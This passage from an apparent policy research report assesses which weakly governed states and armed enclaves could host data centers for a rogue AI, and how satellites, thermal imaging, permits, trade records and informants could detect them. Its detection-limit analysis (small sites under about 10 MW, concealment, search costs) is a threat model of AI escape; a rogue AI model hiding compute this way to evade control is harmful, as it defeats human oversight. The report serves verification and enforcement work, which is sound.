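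If the site were cut off from the internet, its AI could no longer hack foreign systems, earn money online, deceive people abroad or coordinate large numbers of agents elsewhere. It also couldn't order parts or consult outside experts, so the site would gradually lose capacity as hardware broke. This would nearly defeat an AI whose main threat was cybercrime, but an AI designing a pathogen might need to get only one document out.

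Containing the second kind of AI would require cutting off almost all communication. A 10,000-word document is about 60 kilobytes, which the slowest satellite phone could send within minutes, and a person could carry a whole model across the border. Even ordinary agent work could partly continue over a small remaining connection. If 1% of Niger's capacity stayed up and the site could use all of it, the site would have 2 Gbit/s. That is more than enough to send everything 700,000 agents could write, but it would carry only about a third of what they would otherwise read.

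## What kinds of country could host what

Researchers have found very little AI compute in weakly governed states. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first map of the AI chips that public cloud companies rent out. According to TIME, they found such chips in only 30 countries and called places with none to rent "Compute Deserts". A later Oxford study found them in 32 countries according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, or 33 according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 had chips suited to training advanced models, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

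A blank on these maps is weak evidence that a country has no AI chips. *The geography of AI compute* describes the OECD's version of the method, which checks nine large cloud companies' websites to see which types of chip they offer in each location. The method doesn't show how many chips there are, and it would miss a rogue AI's site as well as machines that governments and private companies keep for their own use.

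### Working sites and announcements

Africa has 0.6% of the world's data center capacity, according to Africa Confidential. *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (Kemelova, 2026) puts the world total at about 120 GW, so Africa would have roughly 700 MW. Most of that serves banks, phone companies and other ordinary customers.

The best-documented AI cluster in Africa is at a Cape Town data center owned by the African technology company Cassava. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers placed it 36th in the world in June 2026. The processor core count in its entry exactly matches 248 servers with eight Nvidia H200s each, or 1,984 chips. Such a cluster needs about 3 MW and could run about 2,800 agents at the rate Artificial Analysis measured for H200s.

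Cassava's announcements are much larger. Its founder told ITWeb that 12,000 chips for five sites had already reached Cape Town, but CIO Africa put the first delivery at about 3,000. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* still describes the company's sites in Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco as plans.

| Country | Project | Size | Status |
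|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Cassava, Cape Town | About 2,000 H200s (3 MW) | Working in June 2026 |
| South Africa | A second AI cloud | 400 Nvidia chips | Announced in 2026 |
| Nigeria | Airtel, Lagos | 38 MW | Under construction in August 2025, due in 2026 |
| Morocco | Nexus AI Factory, near Casablanca | 40 MW at first, 500 MW later | Announced |
| Armenia | Firebird, Hrazdan | 300 MW by the end of 2027 | First part open |
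| Kazakhstan | Data Center Valley, Ekibastuz | 304 MW in the first phase | Under construction, due in 2027 |

Nigeria is the only country in the table that clearly counts as weakly governed, and Airtel's budget for its 38 MW site there is too small to fill it with AI servers. allAfrica's *Airtel Nigeria Bets $120m On Ai With New Hyperscale Data Centre* reports that the first AI chips had arrived, but the budget is only $3.2 million per megawatt, about a tenth of Abilene's. Even if Airtel spent all of it on AI servers, it could buy only about 5,000 to 8,000 H100e. Most of the site's capacity must therefore be for ordinary servers or for machines that customers bring. According to TechCabal, Nigeria has about 16 working data centers of all kinds.

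The Moroccan plan shows a similar gap. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a 500 MW project, but the $1.2 billion budget reported by The African Mirror would pay for about 40 MW at Abilene's prices. tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* notes that several African announcements in 2026 stated an intention but did not specify a number of servers or a building.

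Smaller projects have also appeared in East and Central Africa. *Atlancis Technologies Launches East & Central Africa's First GPU-Powered AI Factory* (Wolfenden, 2025) covers one launched by a Kenyan company. CIO Africa reports that the IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, lent $100 million to Raxio, which builds shared data centers in DR Congo, Ethiopia, Mozambique and other countries. Raxio's customers mostly need ordinary servers, but running its data centers gives those countries some experience with power, cooling and repairs.

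### States with surplus hydropower

Ethiopia's Bitcoin mines already have land, substations and power contracts, so converting one to AI would be faster than building a new site. The owner would still have to add batteries, better cooling and a fast internal network, which Bitcoin machines don't need. Ethiopia also has some people who can run such a site. The International Trade Administration reports that several data centers have recently opened in Addis Ababa, and that a law requiring companies to store Ethiopian data in the country should create demand for more.

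The main risk for an Ethiopian site is drought. If the state power company cut a 100 MW site's supply to 23%, as it did with the mines, the site would need about 13 tankers of diesel a day to make up the difference.

Most of DR Congo's surplus is undeveloped hydropower. The Congo River at Inga could supply tens of thousands of megawatts, but the two dams there have a capacity of about 1,800 MW, and mines in the southeast compete for their output. The owners of the Kamoa-Kakula copper mine, who include a Canadian and a Chinese company, paid to refurbish a 178 MW turbine at Inga in return for electricity. They also keep diesel generators because the supply is unreliable. A rich foreign company can therefore get 100 MW in DR Congo, but it has to help build the supply, which will still be unreliable.

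Even the contested east of DR Congo has had a small computing site. Virunga National Park, where several armed groups operate, began mining Bitcoin in 2020 with power from its own hydroelectric plant. Unlike most places in the region, the park has its own rangers and foreign donors.

Laos has more hydropower than it uses. It gets over 95% of its electricity from dams, but droughts and floods make the output unstable, according to Smart City Korea's *Laos' New Energy Strategy and Opportunities for Korean Companies* (2025). Neighbors already buy much of the surplus. Reccessary reports that Vietnam's electricity imports from Laos grew by nearly 120% in a year. An AI company could easily outbid Vietnam, because electricity is a small part of its costs, but the Lao government would have to break or renegotiate its export contracts to free up a gigawatt.

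The Lao government firmly controls most of its territory, so if a site stayed open, the government would more likely be unwilling to close it than unable to. Corruption could still stop officials from carrying out its orders.

### Oil and gas states with contested authority

Nigeria's grid supplies only around 5,000 MW to more than 200 million people. The Tony Blair Institute put the average number of blackouts in sub-Saharan Africa at 87 a year in 2024, compared with one in North America. Large Nigerian companies respond by generating their own power. The Dangote refinery near Lagos, for example, has a 435 MW power station, several times what a 100 MW data center would need.

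A lack of money therefore seems more likely than a lack of power to stop a 100 MW site in Nigeria. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports over $5 billion of foreign data center investment in the country since 2020, but that total includes announced projects that may never open. A full 100 MW of new AI equipment would cost about $3 billion, which is more than half as much as the total since 2020.

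Nigeria's government is also weaker in some places than in others. Armed groups control or terrorize parts of the north, but the police could enter a data center in central Lagos if someone ordered them to. The greater risk there would be that the owner had bribed whoever gives the orders.

Iraq has plenty of flared gas near Basra, but armed groups that only partly obey the government operate across much of the country. This puts energy supplies at risk. In the autonomous Kurdish region, a consortium led by companies from the United Arab Emirates runs the Khor Mor gas field, which fuels most of the region's power stations. An attack in November 2025 stopped production, and much of the region lost electricity. A 100 MW site there could suddenly lose its fuel despite having a capable foreign supplier.

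In Libya, rival administrations control the west and the east, and forces loyal to the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar hold most of the oil fields. Haftar could protect a data center near those fields without the consent of the government in Tripoli. But Libyan factions often shut down oil production to gain leverage, as they did for over a month in 2024. Each shutdown would also cut off the fuel for a data center that ran on flared gas.

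DR Congo, Iraq and Libya have long been on the list of embargoed countries to which the United States restricts chip exports. Nigeria has not, so a buyer there would probably find it easier to get chips lawfully.

### The fraud compounds on Myanmar's border

Some possible hosts lie outside any recognized government's control. The best-documented are the mostly Chinese-run scam towns on Myanmar's border with Thailand, which local militias protect. In 2023 and again in 2025, Thailand cut off the electricity it had been supplying to these towns, which makes them a rare test of what an armed enclave can keep running after a neighbor cuts its power.

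Shwe Kokko, one of the largest of these towns, had a contract for 8 MW of Thai power. Phaicharoen and Boonreak's *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar* reports that Thailand ended the supply in June 2023 after Myanmar's military government decided not to renew the contract. It cites an anonymous source who said the local militia leader had threatened to close the main border crossing in retaliation. The town had only five to ten generators at the time. Thailand soon cut the internet connection as well, but the operators found ways around both cuts, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar’s cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown*.

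The second cut, in February 2025, was much broader. Thailand stopped supplying 20.37 MW to five border areas (Bangkok Post, *Power cut to scam centres along Myanmar border*) and banned exports of 11 types of goods, including fuel, generators and solar panels (Frontier Myanmar). But large generators had already been arriving in one of the towns, and Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) shows Shwe Kokko lit up that day.

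Ordinary residents suffered more than the gangs. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) describes the disruption to households and hospitals in the nearby town of Myawaddy. A rescue worker there told The Japan Times (2025) that three out of four people had come to rely on solar panels.

The compounds were still running months later. Petchkaew's *The world's cyber scam hub in Myanmar gets even dirtier* found that office buildings had rows of large generators running in rotation around the clock. Shwe Kokko looked dimmer than before, but workers said business continued as usual. One worker claimed that a single large business had over a hundred generators of more than 800 kilovolt-amperes each. Together, these could produce about 64 MW, eight times the town's former supply, so the claim is probably exaggerated or includes many smaller machines.

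The enclave could therefore probably sustain the 8 MW that Shwe Kokko used to buy, or somewhat less. That is close to the needs of a 10 MW data center. Fuel would be expensive. A smuggler told Petchkaew that diesel he bought for about $1 a liter in Thailand could sell for up to $2.50 across the river. At $2.50 a liter, a 10 MW site would spend $55 million a year on diesel, compared with $22 million at the Thai price. That is still less than a fifth of the cost of building the site with new chips.

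The compounds' internet supply has been just as hard to cut off. After SpaceX disabled their Starlink terminals in October 2025, some gangs south of Myawaddy switched to fiber from the town, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. Thailand had said it had cut the cross-border lines. Satellite service remains vulnerable elsewhere in Myanmar too. DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026) reports an outage in the west of the country.

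Physical force has had mixed results. In July 2026, the military government said it had demolished 69 buildings in the Shwe Kokko area. Residents called this political theater and said the scams continued, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*. By September, fighting nearby had pushed some gangs deeper into militia territory. In November, DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko* (2026) reported that others were moving to Payathonzu, another border town.

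A scam gang can survive by trucking its workers, phones and laptops to another building, but a data center could not. A 10 MW AI site has about 60 heavy racks connected to transformers, pipes and pumps, and its operator would need months to build a replacement. The scam compounds are good evidence that an enclave can withstand a cutoff of power and internet, but weak evidence that a data center there could withstand a ground attack.

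### Enclaves with their own power stations

The United Wa State Army, one of Myanmar's strongest armed groups, has a more secure power supply than the scam compounds. Shan Human Rights Foundation's *New coal-fired power plant in Mong Hsat* (2026) describes a coal plant that the army has run since November 2025 to supply a military base and factories. The plant was originally planned at 30 MW, but it is unclear whether it was built that large. About 150 workers built it under Chinese technicians, and its coal comes from a mine 35 km away.

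A plant of that size could power a 10 MW data center, and Thailand could not stop it by banning fuel exports. China would have more influence because the group would probably need Chinese parts and technicians. Neighbors can also prevent such plants from opening. In 2001, Thai residents worried about pollution blocked trucks carrying equipment for an earlier 12 MW plant, and the project collapsed.

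Transnistria, the breakaway strip of Moldova, has far more generating capacity than either Myanmar enclave. Its Soviet-era power station has a nominal capacity of about 2,500 MW, enough on paper for a 1 GW site. But it ran mainly on free Russian gas, which stopped arriving through Ukraine on January 1, 2025. Within days, Transnistria had rolling blackouts and most of its industry had shut down. A small coal mine under an enclave's control may therefore be more useful to it than a huge power station that depends on imported gas.

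### Better-governed states outside the hubs

Countries with functioning governments, such as Malaysia and Kazakhstan, can host much more compute. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia has 473 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. With cooling and other overhead, it probably needs about 600 MW, which is already more than half the power of a 1 GW site.

Kazakhstan is at an earlier stage. *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029* (2026), an Astana Times report, describes three buildings of 68, 164 and 72 MW next to coal power stations in the northeast. In November 2026, workers were laying foundations for the first and had finished 70% of the excavation for the second. All three should open in 2027. For the next phase, the government has only preliminary agreements covering 480 MW and is negotiating over another 240 MW.

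The official figures have changed several times. Aq Zhaiyq's *В 20 раз мощнее столичного* put the first center at 125 MW and described it as 20 times as powerful as the one in the capital, which would put the capital's center at about 6 MW. In August, the government said the first building would have 50 MW, and The Times of Central Asia's *Data Center Valley* noted that the government had not explained how this fit with the earlier plan.

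Kazakhstan's grid is seven times as large as Kenya's, with a record peak of 17,724 MW in 2025. A 1 GW site would use about 6% of that, within the planners' 10% rule. But Kemelova reports that Kazakhstan used more electricity that year than it generated, 124.6 TWh compared with 123.1 TWh. Officials forecast a 2.8 GW surplus in 2029, but this depends on adding 13 GW of capacity by then.

Armenia shows how quickly foreign companies can equip a small country. NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* reports that Firebird, a cloud company in which NVIDIA plans to invest, opened its first site in just over six months. Firebird intends to have more than 70,000 of NVIDIA's newest chips there by the end of 2027. At full size the project would need 300 MW, a heavy load for a country of 3 million people.

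### Which host could support which size

For each host, the table gives a judgment and the constraint that would matter most. It assumes a determined foreign backer has about three years to build the site. "Yes" means the country already has a comparable site or could readily build one. "Security" means protection from attack or seizure, and "backers" means few people or governments would risk the money.

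| Host | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Likely: chips | Likely: chips | Possible: drought | Unlikely: drought |
| DR Congo | Likely: chips | Possible: steady power | Possible: grid | Unlikely: grid |
| Laos | Likely: chips | Likely: chips | Possible: chips | Unlikely: power sold abroad |
| Nigeria | Likely: steady power | Likely: steady power | Possible: backers | Unlikely: backers |
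| Iraq | Likely: chips | Possible: chips | Possible: security | Unlikely: power |
| Libya | Likely: chips | Possible: security | Unlikely: security | Unlikely: backers |
| Myanmar's scam compounds | Likely: chips | Possible: fuel | No: power | No: power |
| Wa territory, Myanmar | Likely: chips | Possible: chips | Unlikely: power | No: power |
| Transnistria | Likely: chips | Possible: gas supply | Unlikely: gas supply | Unlikely: gas supply |
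| Kazakhstan | Yes: no serious limit | Yes: no serious limit | Likely: construction time | Possible: power |
| Malaysia | Yes: no serious limit | Yes: no serious limit | Yes: no serious limit | Possible: American licenses |

Chips are the main constraint on most of the small sites because almost any host can find a few megawatts of power. The 100 MW column is the least certain. Whether Ethiopia or Iraq could host such a site depends less on the country than on whether a foreign backer would risk $3 billion there.

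### Whether capacity and weak government can coexist

Aykut and colleagues find that data centers tend to go where electricity is reliable, fiber networks are strong and rules are predictable. This gives some support to the view that any country able to host a large site is not weakly governed. But this pattern reflects companies' preferences, and a rogue AI, or a government helping one, might accept a much worse location.

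A large site also needs order only inside its fence and along the routes that bring its power, supplies and data. Foreign companies have often created that much order in states that lacked it elsewhere. During Angola's civil war, for instance, an American company kept producing oil in Cabinda province while Cuban troops guarded its installations.

The Mozal aluminum smelter in Mozambique is an even closer comparison, because a smelter, like a data center, needs a large, constant supply of electricity. Mozambique is one of the world's poorest countries, and Mozal opened there in 2000, eight years after a civil war ended. It used about 950 MW, nearly as much as a 1 GW data center. Foreign companies owned most of it, and it kept running while insurgents seized towns in the far north.

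The Mozal smelter could grow that large because its electricity came through South Africa's much bigger grid, which gave South Africa's state power company leverage over it. In December 2025, its main owner, South32, announced that it would mothball the plant in March 2026 because it could not get affordable power under a new contract. A weakly governed state can host a load of almost a gigawatt, but perhaps only by relying on a stronger neighbor that can cut off the power.

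Criminal enclaves need order too. Ivan Franceschini, who has studied scam compounds for years, told Petchkaew that the compounds "need stability to operate." In eastern Myanmar, militias provide that stability. In the Golden Triangle zone in Laos, a US-sanctioned Chinese casino operator with a 99-year lease does much the same.

The skeptic is therefore right that someone has to keep order around a large site, but it doesn't have to be the national government. The main question for anyone trying to shut a site down is who the people keeping order answer to. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. Washington could order such a company to shut down a site in Nigeria even if the Nigerian government could not enforce its own order, as long as the company still controlled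 the building.

A militia leader in Myanmar answers to no court, but probably couldn't supply a site with more than about 10 MW of power. A 100 MW site beyond the reach of both the host government and cooperative foreign governments would need a richer protector, most likely a company or government from a country that refused to help shut it down.

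## How visible a data center is to outside observers

Foreign governments can press a site's protector to shut it down only if they know the site exists. A large data center is easy to spot once someone looks in the right place, but a small one resembles many ordinary buildings. Even a clear photograph doesn't show who is using the computers inside.

### What each method can detect

Free daylight images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Identifying equipment requires sharper commercial images, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels 30 centimeters wide or smaller. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. But Chinese substations are often indoors,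 and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Thermal satellites measure heat, so they can show whether a finished data center is running, but they are much better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, writes in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its 3.5-meter pixels reveal which chillers and substation units are active. A SatVu image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, distinguishes active areas from dormant ones, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Few such images are available. The space news site Payload reports that the camera on SatVu's first satellite failed, and the second satellite launched only in March 2026. Each image also covers just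 16 square kilometers, so photographing all of DR Congo once would take almost 150,000 of them.

A data center's power supply can also help reveal it. Transmission lines to aluminum smelters are visible even in public satellite images, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the largest data centers need comparable lines. Utility records can reveal a customer whose demand, like a data center's, barely changes between day and night, but smelters, cold stores, large hospitals and Bitcoin mines have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten count 137 Bitcoin mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW, and conclude that a steady 10 MW load doesn't by itself identify an AI site.

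Permits and trade records can add details that images lack. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that customs data can show where chips, transformers and chillers went.

The same paper suggests rewarding employees, contractors and local residents who report undeclared sites. Informants are most useful during construction because so many people are involved. If each of the roughly 200 people needed to build a 10 MW site independently had a 1% chance of telling an outsider, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. For a permanent staff of 25, the chance would be 22%, and in either case the outsider would still have to believe the report.

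### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually find data centers by following leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large patch of cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes they come across a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

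They then estimate the site's capacity, mostly from its cooling equipment:

1. They identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and fans.
2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. They multiply by the number of units and subtract an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting, which gives the IT power.
4. They multiply the IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the power of the whole site.
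5. They estimate the number of chips from the IT power and from what they know of the owner's chip purchases.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using a model, they estimated the total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

The method is not always accurate. Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, but the model is probably less accurate than this range suggests because the researchers had tuned it on some of the same data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin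 for evaporative towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Comparing several independent sources helps. For Abilene, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. On December 3, 2026, its estimated coverage was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A small research group found this large share in about a year, using mostly public sources. But it looked for the biggest sites first, and most of their owners had announced them, so its coverage is weak evidence of how many small, unannounced sites it would find if it looked for them.

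The last step of the procedure would also work badly for a rogue site. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from the owner. For example, it assumes that a new Google building contains Google's latest chips. That inference is impossible when the owner is unknown. The chip type matters because a 10 MW site can run more than 20 times as many agents on GB300s as on H200s.

### Company claims checked from above in Ajman and Memphis

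*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study, compares satellite images of two sites with what companies had said. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization best known for its work on nuclear weapons, published it. The study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database.

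The first site is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But in an image from April 3, the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

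A May 2024 image, taken five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units at Ajman, but nothing that indicates a data center. To identify the same scene as a data center in a country where no company had announced one, an analyst would have to get a tip or wait for the substation and cooling equipment to appear.

The second site is Colossus in Memphis. SpaceXAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. The study argues that a satellite could also have caught the violation.

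Images also gave a fair idea of the site's power supply. The local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 MW, and a newer one looked about the same size, so the author inferred another 150 MW. The utility's later statements roughly confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

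Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because they don't readily reveal the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. FAS replies that images can still verify construction progress and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are closer than they sound, because FAS concedes that satellites can't see individual chips. Epoch AI's work has since shown that cooling equipment gives a usable estimate of power capacity. Actual power use is still hard to determine, since an image doesn't show how fast the cooling fans are turning.

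The study concludes that optical images are poorly suited to finding previously unknown data centers, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. Both sites it examined were already publicly known.

### Where detection weakens

AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested a software classifier for identifying data centers (Clymer 2025). It found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these results, don't say how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, so it is unclear how reliably the classifier detects sites of that size.

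Four misses are also a small sample. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The largest missed site had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites between that size and 10 MW, and the true limit could be well below 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar limit by looking at the equipment that sites of different sizes need. About 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, but cooling them would usually take large towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so heavy cooling equipment beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100e has equipment similar to that of a hotel or hospital, and a site with 100 H100e could fit entirely in a 12-meter container.

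They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable and that smaller sites are much harder to detect, assuming nobody is trying to hide them. Concealment would make detection harder at every size. They don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They also stress that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities.

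There are many more small data centers than large ones. A 2023 estimate cited in the same paper puts the number above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW, but not every site above 0.1 MW.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more pessimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a national government could probably hide a site of that size. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers. However, they are concerned with a capable state deceiving a rival. A weakly governed state could offer much less help with secrecy because it might not be able to keep its own officials quiet.

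All these limits depend on power, but the danger depends on what the chips can do. If chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year, a 10 MW site built in 2029 could have almost three times the compute of one built now. A 1 MW site with new chips can already run twice as many agents as a 10 MW site with H200s, and would be much harder to find.

### What changes in a weakly governed state

Much of the paperwork that Epoch AI relies on would be missing in a weakly governed state. Epoch AI says that permits are among its best sources for future plans, but that their publication varies widely, especially outside the United States. A state that doesn't enforce air quality rules won't have a file listing a site's generators. Its utility may not know who its customers are, and a site that generates its own power won't be a customer at all. If the site's backers were working for a rogue AI, they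 wouldn't issue press releases either.

Exporters would still have records of the equipment they sold to a weakly governed state. Analysts would learn little from the record of a transformer sold to a 10 MW site, because mines and cement works buy similar ones. A 100 MW site would need equipment that few customers there ever order, so its orders would stand out more.

A large steady load is also rarer on a small grid. Ten megawatts was about 0.01% of demand on PJM's American grid before the July 2026 disturbance, but it would be 4% of Rwanda's peak and 8% of Zanzibar's. Engineers in a small grid's control room would probably notice such a load, and so might anyone who obtained their data. Africa also has few ordinary data centers. It has 0.6% of the world's data center capacity, so if its sites had the same mix of sizes as the world's, only two to eight would have been above 10 MW in 2023.

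Other industries can still unintentionally make an AI data center harder to identify. An AI site among Ethiopia's Bitcoin mines would have similar substations and the same steady power demand, and its thermal image might look much like the one from Rockdale. The same site would be more conspicuous in Niger or South Sudan.

If a data center ran on gas that would otherwise be flared, satellites would show the flare shrinking or going out. A 10 MW site would use all the gas from one average flare and part of another, or a small share of the gas from a very large one. Most flares that go out do so for other reasons, such as a well running dry, a company building a pipeline, or a Libyan faction shutting down an oil field. A missing flare would be a reason to look at the area, but new generators and cooling equipment beside the well would be much stronger evidence.

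The size of the search area may be the biggest practical difficulty. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometers, and DR Congo is more than 1,200 times as large. At the lowest commercial price that FAS quotes, $15 per square kilometer, imaging all of DR Congo once would cost about $35 million. A major government could easily afford that, but a research group could not. Analysts could narrow the search to places near power lines, dams, oil fields, ports and good roads, since a 100 MW site needs either a strong grid connection or a lot of fuel.

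Aircraft can take closer pictures than satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can refuse to let aircraft in, but a weakly governed state may be unable to enforce a refusal. On the ground, outsiders would face more danger than in Memphis, but reporters have still described the generators in Myanmar's scam compounds. Residents beside such a site have reason to fear its guards, so informants may be fewer or may speak only after they leave.

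### How a scarcity of similar buildings helps

Suppose analysts are looking for one hidden 10 MW site. They might have to examine 50,000 large buildings in a rich country but only 500 in a poor one. A satellite search flags 90% of real sites and, by mistake, 2% of ordinary buildings. A thermal check then keeps 90% of the flagged real sites and 20% of the false alarms. That leaves about 200 false alarms in the rich country and about 2 in the poor one. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the base rate, which is the share of searched buildings that are real sites.

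The last column is for a 1 MW site in the poor country. It assumes that analysts must consider 5,000 smaller buildings and that the satellite search flags only 40% of real sites and 10% of ordinary buildings.

| | Rich country, 10 MW | Poor country, 10 MW | Poor country, 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings to examine | 50,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| False alarms after the satellite search | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
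| False alarms after the thermal check | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Chance that a remaining building is the site, if the country has one | 0.4% | 29% | 0.4% |
| The same chance, if there is a 1-in-10 chance that the country has one | 0.04% | 4% | 0.04% |

With the same tools, observers would still have to visit about 200 buildings in the rich country and two or three in the poor one. For the 1 MW site, the poor country is no easier to search.

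Even a 4% chance would be far too low to justify an airstrike, but it would easily justify a visit. If visitors to the remaining buildings found nothing, the chance that the poor country had a 10 MW site would fall from 10% to about 2%. Some chance would remain because the two checks together miss 19% of real sites.

### Who is using the building

A visible site may still have an unknown user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site's IT power as 237 MW and its compute as 199,000 H100e, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative", even though the campus is well documented and owned by Google. The user could be harder to identify in a weakly governed state, where a site might belong to a shell company that rents its machines to customers in several countries, possibly including a rogue AI.

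*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes requiring cloud companies and host governments to report data centers that break international rules, since they should learn of violations before foreign inspectors do. A failure to report would suggest that the company or government was complicit. That inference is unreliable in a weakly governed state, where the government may not have reported a violation because it didn't know about it, or because the officials who knew had taken bribes.

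Outside observers can't tell what a data center is being used for from its heat, power use and buildings, because a rogue AI running agents uses the same machines as a company running a lawful chatbot. To tell them apart, investigators would need network data, financial records, an informant or access to the computers. They might also trace a cyberattack to a network in a particular town, then use images to find the building.

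### From finding a site to stopping it

Someone eventually has to go inside a suspected data center to confirm what it holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors visit any place suspected of having many chips. In Memphis, residents could complain to officials who had power over the company. In Goma or on Myanmar's border, inspectors would need permission from whichever armed group held the area, and that group might be the one protecting the site.

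Governments could respond to ambiguous evidence in steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists requests for clarification, focused investigations, temporary pauses and partial penalties, with sanctions and cyber or military attacks among the options for serious violations. The milder steps depend on a host government that can answer questions and carry out a pause. Without one, foreign governments might have few options between cutting off supplies and using force, and they would want much better evidence before using force.

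Foreign governments have more options if a site is detected early. A 100 MW site takes about two years to build even in the compute hubs, and satellites can see the earthworks from the first months. If analysts identified the site while its foundations were being laid, governments could still block deliveries of chips and transformers. A 10 MW site takes about a year to build and is less visible. If analysts first noticed it from the heat of its cooling system, the chips would already be running and it would be too late to block their delivery.
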